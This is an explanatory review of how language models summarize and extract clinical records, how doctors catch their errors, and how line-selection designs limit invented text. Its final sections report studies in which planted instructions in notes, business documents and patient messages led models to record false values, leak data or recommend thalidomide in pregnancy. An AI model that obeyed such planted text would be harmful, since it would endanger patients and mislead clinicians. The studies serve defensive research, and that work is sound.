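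Human experts did much better than the models on the 100 full articles. Their summaries, from NEJM Journal Watch, were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reports this as five times more likely, and the paper's own abstract says nearly five times. But an odds ratio exaggerates the difference in likelihood when an outcome is common. If half the experts' summaries had contained such a conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 83% of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice as many. The comparison included versions of GPT-4, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, but not Claude, whose summaries of abstracts stayed closest to the originals.

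These figures don't measure how often summaries turned into advice. Models most often replaced a quantified statement with an unquantified one, and a change of tense alone was enough to count. Peters and Chin-Yee also did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader statement. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch objects that what counts as a mistake depends on what the summary is for. "The drug reduces knee pain" may be enough for a patient who wants to know whether a treatment works, but a doctor whose patient is 20 years older than anyone in the trial needs the detail it leaves out.

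Peters and Chin-Yee accept that broad statements can be useful, but argue that someone who asks only for a summary of a text should get the text's own conclusions. That seems right for clinical use, since the reader often can't tell from the summary that anything is missing. A faithfulness judge may also miss the omission. In one FACTS prompt, the user asks for a summary of a French hospital's study of pregnancies in women aged 40 and over. If a model generalized those patients' results to all older mothers, a judge could easily rate the claim as supported by the document.

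How much such wording matters also depends on the reader. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) found in *Generics in science communication* that laypeople, scientists and language models interpret unquantified claims such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events" differently. A scientist may therefore approve a summary that a patient will take to mean something else. The study examined how people interpreted the sentences and does not show that they would choose a different treatment.

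Lowering the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into a model's choice of words, did seem to help. At a temperature of 0, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at 0.7. A hospital that builds its own summarizer can often choose this setting, but a doctor who pastes a paper into a chat window usually can't.

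## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

Readers can check an extraction against its source, but a busy doctor may never open it. To measure how many errors people catch, researchers plant mistakes in drafts or compare a model's draft with the version a doctor signed.

### Why a missing fact is hard to see

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit of three commercial AI scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the notes. Two of them documented physical examinations in consultations held by telephone. A doctor who made such a call can tell at once that the note is wrong. If the scribe leaves out an allergy the patient mentioned, the note reads normally, and the doctor has to remember the allergy or check the transcript to notice the omission.

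Fox and colleagues measured this difference in software that checks notes. They built 500 pairs of notes that were identical except for one error. In 298 pairs the flawed note lacked a fact from the consultation, and in 202 it contained an added or altered one. Language models scored the notes against the transcript, and the researchers tested how well those scores separated the flawed note from the sound one, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Eight versions of the checker scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when something was added or altered, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when something was missing. The researchers attribute the lower scores to the model having nothing to look up when it is asked whether anything is missing. Detection improved when the software first listed the facts in the transcript and then searched the note for each one, but the better of two such methods still found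 only 36.9% of the notes with omissions.

People may not share this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which doctors caught omissions about as often as objective errors, though they caught only a quarter to a third of each. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and four of the replies contained errors. The similar rates may not carry over to discharge summaries, because a doctor has a fair idea of what a reply to one message should cover, but nobody knows a chart with hundreds of notes that well.

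Checking for omissions takes much more reading than checking for hallucinations. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents software that flags sentences for a reviewer to check. For one set of discharge summaries, the software had to flag only eight sentences of the summary to cover 95% of the hallucinations. To cover 91% of the omissions, it had to flag 236 sentences of the source record, or about two-thirds of an average record of about 359 sentences. GPT-5 decided what counted as an error, so the exact numbers might differ if doctors decided, but a reviewer who wants to find omissions clearly still has to read most of the record.

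### What doctors leave in after editing

Human review removes errors. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human checking cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) had 17 physicians in Kyoto write discharge summaries and referrals for six fictional eye patients. About half of the physicians started from drafts that Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite had produced by filling a template with facts from the record. On most measures of quality, their edited documents were better than both the unedited drafts and the documents that colleagues wrote without a model, but they saved no significant time.

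Editing can also remove information that should have stayed. In a South Korean study of emergency discharge notes, completeness fell from 4.34 to 4.23 out of 5 when physicians edited the model's drafts, according to the urgent care journal JUCM. The edited notes were still more complete than those the same physicians wrote by hand (4.03).

The best-known evidence that errors survive editing comes from a New York University (NYU) study, *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*. It found that doctors changed less of the model's text than of their colleagues', and it also examined the errors that remained after editing. For 100 hospital stays from December 2023, residents had ten minutes to read each patient's record and three minutes to improve each summary, without knowing whether a doctor or the model had written it. Attending physicians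 then compared the two edited summaries of each stay, making 200 comparisons in total.

In 26% of the comparisons, the attending found fewer false statements in the summary that began as a physician's draft. In 9.5%, the attending found fewer in the one that began as a model's draft, and the rest were ties. The difference was usually slight, and the attendings rated the model's summaries more complete. They attributed many of the false statements to awkward language and events in the wrong order. The ordering errors may have come from the tool used at the time, which had to summarize summaries to fit the record of a long stay into GPT-4. Newer models don't need that workaround.

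Nobody at NYU counted the errors before the residents started, so the study can't show what share the residents missed. The light editing may mean that the drafts needed less work, that the residents trusted fluent text too easily, or both. The researchers acknowledge that the short three-minute limit may have let more errors through. They did not assess harm.

A trial in a paediatric emergency department did count misses by type. Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries*, reports that 58 of the 117 analyzed cases had discharge documents drafted by an open-weight model running on the hospital's own computers. These are the errors that the clinicians caught before signing:

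| Type of error | In the drafts | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported addition | 22 | 18 | 18% |
| Wrongly expanded abbreviation | 22 | 6 | 73% |

The abbreviation "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis, a narrowed heart valve. If the model picks the wrong one, the draft still has a plausible diagnosis where the chart has one, so a quick reader sees nothing out of place. An invented referral stands out more because nothing in the chart corresponds to it.

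This is some evidence against the idea that extraction is easy to check. Clinicians missed most of the errors in expanding abbreviations, a step much like turning a note's wording into a database value. The percentages are rough because there were only 22 errors of each type, but the gap between them is probably too wide to be luck. Yesil gives no figures for omissions.

The clinicians had edited 48 of the 58 drafts, so they weren't just signing them unread. But edit counts are a poor measure of checking, whether they are high or low. Medical Economics (2026) reports with concern that physicians change a median of 9% of the words in an AI-written note and sign nearly one note in seven unchanged. Some of those unchanged notes may have been read carefully and found correct.

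### Links and warning flags

Several hospitals now link each claim to its source to make checking quicker. *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* (Becker's Hospital Review) reports that NYU added such links after its study and planned a randomized trial of the tool's effect on note quality and charting time.

Duke University's health system built Scout, a tool that answers staff questions about a patient and links every claim to the record, with the relevant passage on a card beside the answer. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues had 20 staff members complete ten cases each, half with Scout and half with the record alone. Scout cut the average time from 9.7 minutes to 6.0. On a ten-point scale, senior physicians who didn't know which method had produced each answer scored accuracy about the same (0.20 points higher with Scout, 95% confidence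 interval −0.20 to 0.61) and completeness 0.84 points higher with Scout.

Staff worked faster with Scout without an obvious loss of accuracy, which is encouraging for extraction with links. But the trial compared Scout with no Scout, so it can't show how much the links contributed, and the researchers didn't count how many of Scout's errors the participants caught. Participants also rated their own performance slightly lower when they used Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel less sure of facts they didn't find themselves. If so, that doubt might make them check more.

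Following a link also won't reveal every error. The researchers checked 187 of Scout's claims by hand and found six without proper support. Two were true but badly cited, and some of the others relied on an outdated note that a newer one contradicted. Anyone who clicked on such a link would find a passage that matches Scout's claim, and would have to search for the newer note to discover the problem. An automated checker had flagged all six, along with 11 claims that the chart did support. Stanford's error counts for ChatEHR came from a similar checker, so they may be too high.

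No published experiment seems to have compared how many errors people catch with and without source links. The closest is a small test of the flags in CARE, in which three clinicians completed 75 reviews. They found 50.4% of the omissions themselves without flags and 60.3% with them, and took no longer with the flags. Bedi and colleagues also report a figure of 79.0%, but it includes omissions that the software flagged and the clinician did not pick up. The increase of about 10 percentage points is a fairer estimate of how much the flags helped the clinicians, though it is preliminary because only three took part.

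### When the advice is wrong

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues deliberately gave 27 radiologists some wrong advice to see how they handled it. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

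| Radiologists | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists gave a wrong rating 54.5% of the time. Some would have been wrong without any help, so this is an upper limit on how often the suggestion misled them. The study simulated an image-reading AI, and its suggestions were wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Still, the radiologists made these errors even though they could all check the suggestion against its source, the mammogram, and were trained to judge it.

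*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a larger simulation, with 223 health professionals, in which incorrect AI recommendations made diagnoses less accurate than they were without AI. There is less evidence on language models, but *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomized trial in which physicians showed the same bias in their diagnoses when a language model was wrong.

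*Cognitive reshaping* reports that people defer to a machine more when its output is harder to verify, which favors extraction. It also reports that explanations don't reliably reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer. The second finding weakens the FDA's safeguard of letting a professional review the basis for a recommendation, because the reasoning may persuade the professional even when the recommendation is wrong.

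Ordinary practice may be less alarming than these experiments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. A classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's material from those of doctors who hadn't, and the two groups' diagnoses, tests and treatment plans didn't differ significantly. The researchers didn't plant any bad assessments, so the study doesn't show that the doctors would have rejected one. Doctors in the NOHARM study also left out much of GPT-5.4's good advice, and doctors who habitually ignore the model would leave out some of its bad advice too.

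### Measured miss rates in the harm formula

The invented clinic in the expected-harm example had 400 wrong fields of severity 1 and 100 bad recommendations of severity 2, and its staff missed half of each. This table keeps those errors but replaces the 50% miss rate with measured rates. The extraction rates come from summaries, because comparable figures for database fields are scarce. A radiologist who accepts a wrong rating has already acted on it, so the "acted on" share for radiologists is 100%.

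| Use and type of evidence | Missed | Acted on | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, unsupported additions | 18.2% | 5% | 3.6 |
| Extraction, omissions without flags | 49.6% | 5% | 9.9 |
| Extraction, wrong abbreviations | 72.7% | 5% | 14.5 |
| Advice, draft replies to patients | about 70% | 50% | 70 |
| Advice, very experienced radiologists | 54.5% | 100% | 109 |
| Advice, inexperienced radiologists | 80.2% | 100% | 160 |

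Advice was five times as harmful as extraction in the original example. Here it is between about five and 44 times as harmful, depending on the rows compared. The radiologist figures probably make advice look more harmful than it is. If people followed bad advice only 19.5% of the time, the rate at which Penda's clinical officers fully followed serious alerts, the expected harm would be 39, still 2.7 times the highest figure for extraction.

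So poor checking alone doesn't make extraction the more dangerous use, at least with these inputs. Staff in the original example already missed half the wrong fields, so even if they missed all of them, the harm could only double, from 10 to 20. But the share of missed errors that someone acts on started at 5% and could rise twentyfold. If staff miss 72.7% of wrong fields, extraction becomes as harmful as the draft replies once people or software act on 24% of the missed errors, and as harmful as the very experienced radiologists' case at 37%. A database that feeds every value straight into a dosing calculator would far exceed both thresholds.

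Yesil reports that none of the 117 final records for physicians in the paediatric trial had a discrepancy that reviewers rated as seriously consequential, which suggests that the errors left after review were mostly minor. If that holds elsewhere, the extraction figures in the table are too high. But only 58 of those records began as a model's draft, and zero serious errors in 58 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5% of patients.

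## A system that can only select lines from a guideline

Developers can build a system that cannot print invented wording, rather than rely on reviewers to notice it. *SafeLLM* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2026) tested one on clinical guidelines, the documents that set out how doctors should treat each condition. The model reads a guideline with numbered lines and returns line numbers. An ordinary program then prints those lines and ignores anything else the model wrote.

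### From numbers to text

Here is an invented guideline for gout, a disease that causes attacks of joint pain:

> 1. Suspect gout if a joint becomes hot, swollen and very painful within a day.
> 2. If the joint could be infected, test the fluid before treating.
> 3. Give naproxen 500 mg twice a day.
> 4. Do not give it to patients with reduced kidney function.
> 5. For those patients, give prednisolone 30 mg once a day for five days.
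> 6. Review after 48 hours.

A doctor asks how to treat gout. The model picks this guideline from a list of topics, then reads the numbered text and returns "3-5". The program prints lines 3, 4 and 5 word for word. If the model had returned 9, the program would have had nothing to print.

If the model returns only 3, the program prints "Give naproxen 500 mg twice a day." The quotation is exact, but it leaves out the contraindication (a reason not to use a treatment) in line 4. The omission could harm someone like the woman in the clinic note, whose creatinine had risen to 1.6. If the model returns 3 and 5, "those patients" in line 5 seems to mean the people taking naproxen, and a hurried reader might prescribe both drugs.

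Copied text often loses its context in this way. In *Extractive is not Faithful* (Zhang, Wan and Bansal, 2022), people checked 1,600 news summaries made entirely of copied text and found a misleading or unclear passage in 30% of them. The most common problem, in 15%, was a word such as "he" or "that" with no clear referent. The 16 systems that produced those summaries are now old, and they summarized news rather than guidelines, so the rate may not apply here. An earlier version of SafeLLM, described in *Clean & Clear* (Ive, Jozsa and colleagues, 2025), put the section name before every line. This helps when a line depends on its heading, but not when it depends on the previous line.

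### Why copying gives no guarantee

Ive and colleagues compared line selection with three other methods:

- **Copying.** The model writes out the guideline sentences that answer the question.
- **Minimal safe set.** The model copies the smallest set of sentences that answers the question, and labels each one as an answer, a required detail or safety-critical.
- **Draft first.** The model answers from memory, as a junior doctor might. A second prompt then asks for guideline sentences that support, correct or add to the draft.

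In all three, the model has to retype each sentence, and nothing prevents it from changing a word. *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* (Semin, Dušek and Kasner, 2026) notes that models tend to "fix" text as they copy it, correcting typos, capitalization and even statements that look false.

How often models quote exactly depends on the model and the source. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, told 14 models to support their answers with exact quotations from heart and diabetes guidelines. Allowing for small formatting differences and marked cuts, 66% of GPT-4.1 mini's quotations matched the source, as did 97% of GPT-5.4's and all of Claude Opus 5's. But in *Automated IEP Generation from Traditional Chinese Parent-Teacher Interviews via Corpus-Grounded Feature Diffusion* (2026), GPT-5.4 had to quote parents from ten Chinese interview transcripts,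 and only 47% of its quotations were exact. Models may tidy up speech more than they tidy up the polished prose of a guideline.

Of the four SafeLLM methods, only line selection rules out such changes, because the doctor never sees the model's own wording. A program could also rule them out by comparing every copied sentence with the source and rejecting any that differed. Semin and colleagues instead restrict the model, while it quotes, to tokens that continue a passage in the source. *A Unifying Scheme for Extractive Content Selection Tasks* (2025) points out that developers who reach a model only through a company's interface can't add such a restriction.

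### The clinicians' review

For the main test, two doctors wrote 96 short questions about guidelines at University College London Hospital, such as when to refer a patient with kidney stone pain to urology. Three clinicians then compared the answers from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model from 2025, with the original guidelines.

| Verdict | Line selection | Minimal safe set |
|---|---|---|
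| Very relevant | 69.8% | 85.4% |
| Irrelevant | 4.2% | 6.2% |
| Complete, with nothing superfluous | 62.5% | 51.0% |
| Minor omission | 8.3% | 18.8% |
| Major omission | 0% | 16.7% |
| Minor addition | 22.9% | 12.5% |
| Major addition | 6.2% | 1.0% |

The minimal-set method had 16 answers with major omissions, and line selection had none. In one answer about pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart, the minimal set included the core treatment but omitted the stomach-protecting drug and the cardiology follow-up that the guideline recommends. Line selection more often included too much. When asked whom to contact about a patient with pancreatitis, it also returned sections on imaging and ongoing care.

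Finding no major omissions in 96 answers is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. All three reviewers co-wrote the paper, and they had only 12 questions in common. They agreed unanimously about completeness on six. Each answer received a single completeness label, so one with both an omission and an addition could be counted as only one of the two. That may explain how four answers could be irrelevant when none was labelled as having a major omission, since an irrelevant answer presumably leaves out the lines the doctor needed.

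Ive and colleagues present line selection as an alternative to letting a model rewrite the guideline, but they did not test rewriting. The review therefore can't show that line selection is safer than an ordinary chatbot answer based on the same guideline.

It is also unclear how much of the result comes from the line numbers. The paper describes line selection as finding the minimal set of lines, but the published prompt instructs the model to select the maximum number of relevant lines and to include a line when unsure. The other prompts also differ on this point. The next table gives the same model's automatic scores on the 96 questions. Precision and recall here compare the words in each answer with those in a reference answer. The reference answers averaged 39 words.

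| Method | Amount requested | Words per answer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line selection | Maximum | 109 | 54% | 94% |
| Draft first | Maximum | 118 | 42% | 87% |
| Copying | Minimum | 45 | 79% | 83% |
| Minimal safe set | Minimum | 45 | 74% | 80% |

Answer length follows the instruction closely, so the instruction probably also explains much of the difference in omissions. Line selection still beat the draft-first method, which also asked for the maximum, so the line numbers may help too. A fairer test would ask for the smallest safe set of line numbers.

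### Longer guidelines, longer answers

The London guidelines averaged 746 words. Ive and colleagues also used full guidelines from NICE, the UK body that issues national recommendations, which averaged 5,224 words. GPT-4o mini wrote the 500 questions for this test, and experts checked them. The reference answers averaged 28 words, but the selected lines averaged 223 words with DeepSeek-V3, 225 with Qwen3-235B and 441 with GPT-5 mini. A doctor using GPT-5 mini would have to read most of a page to find an answer of a sentence or two.

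The draft-first method worked better here. Its answers were shorter, at 96 to 193 words, and contained 95% to 97% of the medical terms in the reference answers, compared with 85% to 94% for line selection. The draft may help by giving the model something specific to look for in a long document. But this method relies on the model to copy text, so it doesn't guarantee exact wording as line selection does.

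A developer could combine the two by having the model draft an answer and then return the numbers of the lines that support it. Arvan, Haeri and colleagues (2026), in *UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026*, did something similar in a competition to answer patients' questions from hospital notes. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 drafted answers from the note and then picked out the essential numbered sentences. They reached an F1 of 62.9%, slightly below the 63.7% of the winning entry, which did not draft first. The winner's precision was 60% and its recall was 68%, so it missed about a third of the essential sentences (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2026, *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026*).

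The system can also search for the relevant sections first and number only the lines in those. On cancer guidelines from Somerset, which averaged 3,153 words, this raised line selection's recall from 57% to 65% and cut its answers from 147 words to 117. Recall was low there partly because clinicians had written the reference answers in their own words. But on the NICE guidelines, line selection with this search found only about 72% of the medical terms, perhaps because the search had discarded relevant sections. That figure is uncertain because the published results for this test repeat several columns from the test on full guidelines.

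### What the guarantee covers

A system that can only select lines from a guideline can't invent doses, alter thresholds or make up referrals like those GPT-4 added to emergency summaries. It can still choose the wrong guideline or the wrong lines.

The SafeLLM prompt requires the model to choose exactly one guideline, or the closest one if none fits. Ive and colleagues argue that questions on an acute ward usually concern one main problem, which seems reasonable when the doctor already has a diagnosis. But a doctor who asks about a hot, swollen knee could get exact instructions for gout when the joint is infected.

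The model can also choose the wrong line. *Clean & Clear* includes a sample question on the definition of a hypertensive emergency, which is very high blood pressure with new or worsening organ damage. The definition is on line 0, but the sample answer is "1", the line that defines hypertensive urgency, which doesn't involve such damage. This may be a mistake made in preparing the example. A working system that made the same mistake would quote the guideline accurately but give the definition of a less dangerous condition.

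Choosing too much is also common. *ACL-Verbatim* (Recski, Tóth and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that return only exact passages from research papers. Of the 100 excerpts in the test, 53 contained nothing relevant to the question. With one prompt, Mistral Small returned nothing for only 35 excerpts, so it quoted from at least 18 irrelevant ones. A much smaller model trained for the task returned nothing for 60, so it missed at least seven relevant excerpts.

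The guarantee applies to the text file that the program reads, which may differ from the official guideline. Ive and colleagues converted PDF files to text, cleaned them by hand and did not cover tables or flowcharts. One answer about when to discharge a patient with kidney-stone pain lacked a condition on the stone's size and position because those details were in a table. The program would also print an outdated or maliciously planted line word for word.

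### Quotations inside a written answer

Some products guarantee that quotations match the source but let the model write the text around them. Anthropic (2025) launched Citations, a feature that divides documents into sentences and lets Claude point to them as it writes an answer. According to Anthropic's documentation, software then extracts the quoted text, so every citation leads to a real passage. Endex, a financial software company that uses the feature, reported that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" fell from 10% to 0%. This testimonial has no published method and doesn't separate invented sources from formatting problems.

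Invetech's *Deterministic Quoting* describes a test of a similar design on 60 examples. All the quotations were exact and 92% were relevant. Hallucinations in the surrounding text fell from 12% to 2%, but the design can't rule them out.

An exact quotation may also fail to support the sentence it accompanies. In the test of 14 models, Claude Opus 5 attached an exact quotation to 98% of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37%. For example, it advised starting low-dose aspirin at 12 weeks of pregnancy and quoted a passage that recommended aspirin without mentioning when to start. The best model, GPT-5 mini, fully supported 78% of its claims. Most of the missing support was elsewhere in the sections the models had read, and counting it raised Claude Opus 5's figure to 85%. A doctor who read only the quotations therefore couldn't have confirmed many of the claims that the guidelines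 did support.

Fixed fields guarantee less because they restrict the form of an answer but not its source. On the stroke forms, GPT-4 occasionally chose the wrong side.

### When the selected line is advice

"Give naproxen 500 mg twice a day" is a recommendation, even when a program copies it from a guideline. But if a doctor asks what the guideline recommends for gout and the program prints lines 3 to 5, it is extracting, because the answer depends only on the text. The doctor still decides whether the recommendation applies to a patient.

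Suppose the doctor instead describes the woman with the raised creatinine, whose knee is now hot and swollen, and asks what to give her. If the model returns only line 5, it has in effect decided that she has gout, that her kidney function counts as reduced and that nothing else about her rules out a steroid such as prednisolone. The guideline contains none of those judgements, so the model is giving advice even though it only quotes the guideline.

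Many of SafeLLM's test questions are like this. In one, a doctor describes a patient who took no blood thinners before admission and asks how long to continue fondaparinux, a drug that prevents clots. The NICE questions all include a patient scenario. One describes a 68-year-old with high blood pressure, diabetes, fatigue, swollen ankles and poor kidney results, and asks which tests and treatment to start and when to consider a specialist. To select the right lines, the model has to work out what is probably wrong with the patient.

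The earlier version, which used the small model Llama 3.1 8B, did worse on questions about a particular patient. Seven doctors rated 84.6% of its answers to fixed questions as very relevant, but only 43.8% of its answers to questions they wrote themselves about a patient scenario. The second figure is based on about 16 answers, and the doctors rated all but one of the remaining answers as relevant, so the answers usually came from near the right part of the guideline.

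Those doctors also wanted to know why the model had chosen its lines. The researchers had a related reasoning model write explanations, and the doctors who assessed them rated the reasoning very good in 72% of 18 cases. But the explanations are newly written text, so showing them to doctors brings back the risk of hallucination that line selection was meant to remove.

A system can leave more of the decision to the doctor by printing the whole rule, including its exceptions and alternatives, even when part of it seems unnecessary for the patient. For the woman with the swollen knee, that would mean printing lines 3 to 5 instead of line 5 alone. This adds only two lines when the guideline has six, but with a 5,000-word guideline, printing whole rules could make answers too long for a busy doctor to finish.

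## False and hostile documents

A system that only copies from its source also copies the source's mistakes. If somebody typed the knee patient's current creatinine as 1.0 instead of 1.6, the form would match the note, and a doctor who saw no rise since March might renew the ibuprofen.

Prompt injection is a different threat. In that case, the note still contains the true value of 1.6, but it also contains an instruction for any AI system to report normal kidney function. A model that obeys is unfaithful, because its output contradicts the measurement in the note. A reader can catch this error by comparing the form with the note, whereas finding the typing mistake requires another source, such as the laboratory's own record.

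### One invented detail per patient

In a 2025 experiment described in Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, researchers gave six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 300 short patient cases that each contained one invented medical detail. Depending on the model, 50% to 82% of the outputs repeated the detail or elaborated on it. Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) cite this range in *What the model knows but does not say*.

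The researchers called all these outputs hallucinations, but repeating a false detail is a different error from elaborating on it. Suppose the clinic note mentioned a positive "Marwick test", which doesn't exist. A model that enters "Marwick test: positive" in a form has copied its source faithfully. A model that explains that a positive Marwick test suggests gout, and recommends treatment, has made up a meaning for it. The published range combines the two errors, so it may include outputs that only repeat the detail, as an extraction prompt asks the model to do.

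Adding a one-line caution to the prompt lowered the average from 65.9% to 44.2%, according to Respan, a software vendor. In a similar test by Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (*New Model, Old Risks?*, 2025), GPT-5 adopted or elaborated on the false detail in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A cautionary prompt cut GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, a reduction of nearly nine-tenths, compared with about a third for the older group. GPT-5 could apparently recognize most of the invented details but often didn't question them without the caution.

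A caution helps only when a detail looks wrong. A model may flag a Marwick test because no such test exists, but a mistaken creatinine of 1.0 is an ordinary value, and nothing in the note shows that it is wrong. These rates also cover only cases with an invented detail, so they don't show how often a cautious model would reject something rare but real, which in extraction would mean dropping true entries from the record.

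### False recommendations in discharge notes

A larger study appeared in The Lancet Digital Health in February 2026. According to Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, the researchers tested models on real hospital discharge notes with one fabricated recommendation added to each, health myths from Reddit, and 300 short cases written by physicians. The release mentions nine models and more than a million prompts, but the study covered 20 models and 3.4 million prompts, as *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* also reports.

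The basic prompt asked the model to identify medically incorrect or fabricated information, but the models still accepted the false claim in nearly a third of the basic prompts, and in nearly half of those that used a discharge note. They accepted social-media myths much less often. Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, concludes that how a claim is written affects these models more than whether it is correct.

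The models also received each claim in ten other versions, each with a different kind of faulty argument attached. Most of these arguments lowered acceptance or had little effect. An appeal to popularity cut acceptance to about one in eight, while an appeal to authority raised it slightly. Models may therefore be more likely to accept a false instruction that cites a senior doctor than one that cites public opinion. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the false claims on average, while most of those with over 30 billion accepted less than 25%. Hospitals that run a small model on their own computers to protect patients' privacy may be giving up some resistance to false claims.

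One altered note contained advice that patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus should drink cold milk, and several models accepted it. A model used as an extractor isn't asked to judge whether advice is sound, so a good one would always enter "drink cold milk" under "discharge instructions". That entry is an accurate record of the note, but it becomes dangerous when a nurse, or a program that prints instructions for patients, treats it as approved by a doctor.

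### Choosing between a real guideline and an altered one

Limiting a model to selection doesn't protect against a bad document in the collection. *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools* (Omar, Gorenshtien and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models 500 patient cases, each with two versions of a guideline excerpt, one authentic and one with a single harmful or suspicious change. The models only had to pick the more trustworthy version and could not alter either.

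The models picked the altered version in 40.6% of 10,500 decisions. Guessing would have given 50%. Their choices depended heavily on the type of change:

| Change to the guideline | Altered version chosen |
|---|---|
| Drug warning removed | 61.7% |
| Allergy information removed | 54.9% |
| Contraindication removed | 54.9% |
| Dose changed | 54.2% |
| Planted instruction added | 43.8% |
| Invented citation added | 39.3% |
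| Version marked as out of date | 11.9% |

These rates are less certain than the overall figure because the published counts for the full set of changes add up to 12,002 decisions instead of 10,500. The pattern is still plausible, since a label such as "archived" is easy to spot, while a guideline missing its kidney warning contains no false sentence. Deleting line 4 of the invented gout guideline, for example, would leave five true lines and no warning about naproxen.

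The models could have noticed the missing warning by comparing the two versions, but in 67% of their wrong choices they described the versions as equivalent. They picked whichever version came first 72.7% of the time. They were wrong in 63.3% of decisions when the altered version came first and in 17.7% when it came second. A developer could catch many of the choices that depended only on position by asking twice, with the order reversed, and sending any disagreement to a person.

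Models that reason before answering did better, averaging 71.2% accuracy, compared with 57.4% for the others. The best, DeepSeek Reasoner, was right 78.2% of the time, but its accuracy was below 50% on removed warnings and altered doses. Every model had to choose between two nearly identical texts, one of which was always bad. Real collections would contain far fewer altered guidelines, so the 40.6% figure isn't an estimate of how often a hospital's system would quote one.

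### Instructions planted in business documents

Watson, Bücheler and Richards (2026), in *When the Spec Sheet Lies*, tested injection in work close to form-filling. Five models turned documents such as supplier quotes, chemical safety sheets and shipping manifests into structured records. In 3,000 trials, the researchers planted text meant to change the result, and 65.1% of the attacks succeeded. Three small open models gave in more than 80% of the time on average. GPT-4o and a Claude Sonnet model (the paper calls it both 4.6 and 5) resisted some aims much better than others:

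| Aim of the planted text | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Replace part of the task | 30% | 0% |
| Break the required format | 46% | 1% |
| Leak information | 40% | 2% |
| Leave something out | 63% | 5% |
| Enter a false value | 100% | 45% |

The 63% is derived from GPT-4o's average and does not appear in the paper's text. Claude almost never abandoned its task or format, but it recorded a false value in nearly half of the relevant trials. Watson and colleagues suggest that a request to change a figure looks like an ordinary correction, while an order to ignore earlier instructions stands out.

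The 45% probably overstates how often an attack through a document alone would succeed against this model. In half of the trials, the planted text was at the end of the user's request, where attacks of every kind worked better (73.2% overall, against 57.0% inside a document), and a model has good reason to accept corrections from its user. The scoring may also have counted some failed attacks as successes. In one record, Claude entered the true price of $11,040 and added that it had ignored an instruction to change the price to one cent. If the scoring program searched the whole record for the planted price, it would have counted that warning as a success.

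Warnings can also cause problems. Claude once flagged a confidential reference number as out of place in a supplier's document, but repeated the number in its warning. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), which tested 13 models on injections in web pages, found that some models warn about the planted text and then follow it. The injections rarely succeeded, with rates of 4.2% for small models and 0.6% for closed ones. These rates may be low partly because some models failed to produce any usable answer from a messy page.

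An attack that removes information can be very hard to detect from the output. Hauke and colleagues planted text that made Gemma 3 27B leave the diseases out of summaries of hospital letters, and two physicians who judged only the summaries flagged almost none of them.

### Attacks on medical advice

When a model gives advice, planted text can put a dangerous treatment directly into its answer. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) simulated conversations between patients and three small commercial models. The models made an unsafe recommendation in 102 of 108 conversations with a prompt injection attack and in 4 of 108 without one.

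The researchers then tried to make larger models recommend thalidomide, a drug that causes severe birth defects, to a pregnant patient. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in all five attempts, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in four of five. Fifteen attempts on one scenario are too few to estimate a precise rate, but they show that the models' safety training didn't reliably prevent even this recommendation. The planted text was in the patient's messages, as it might be if malicious software had infected a browser, so these results don't show what a hostile document could do.

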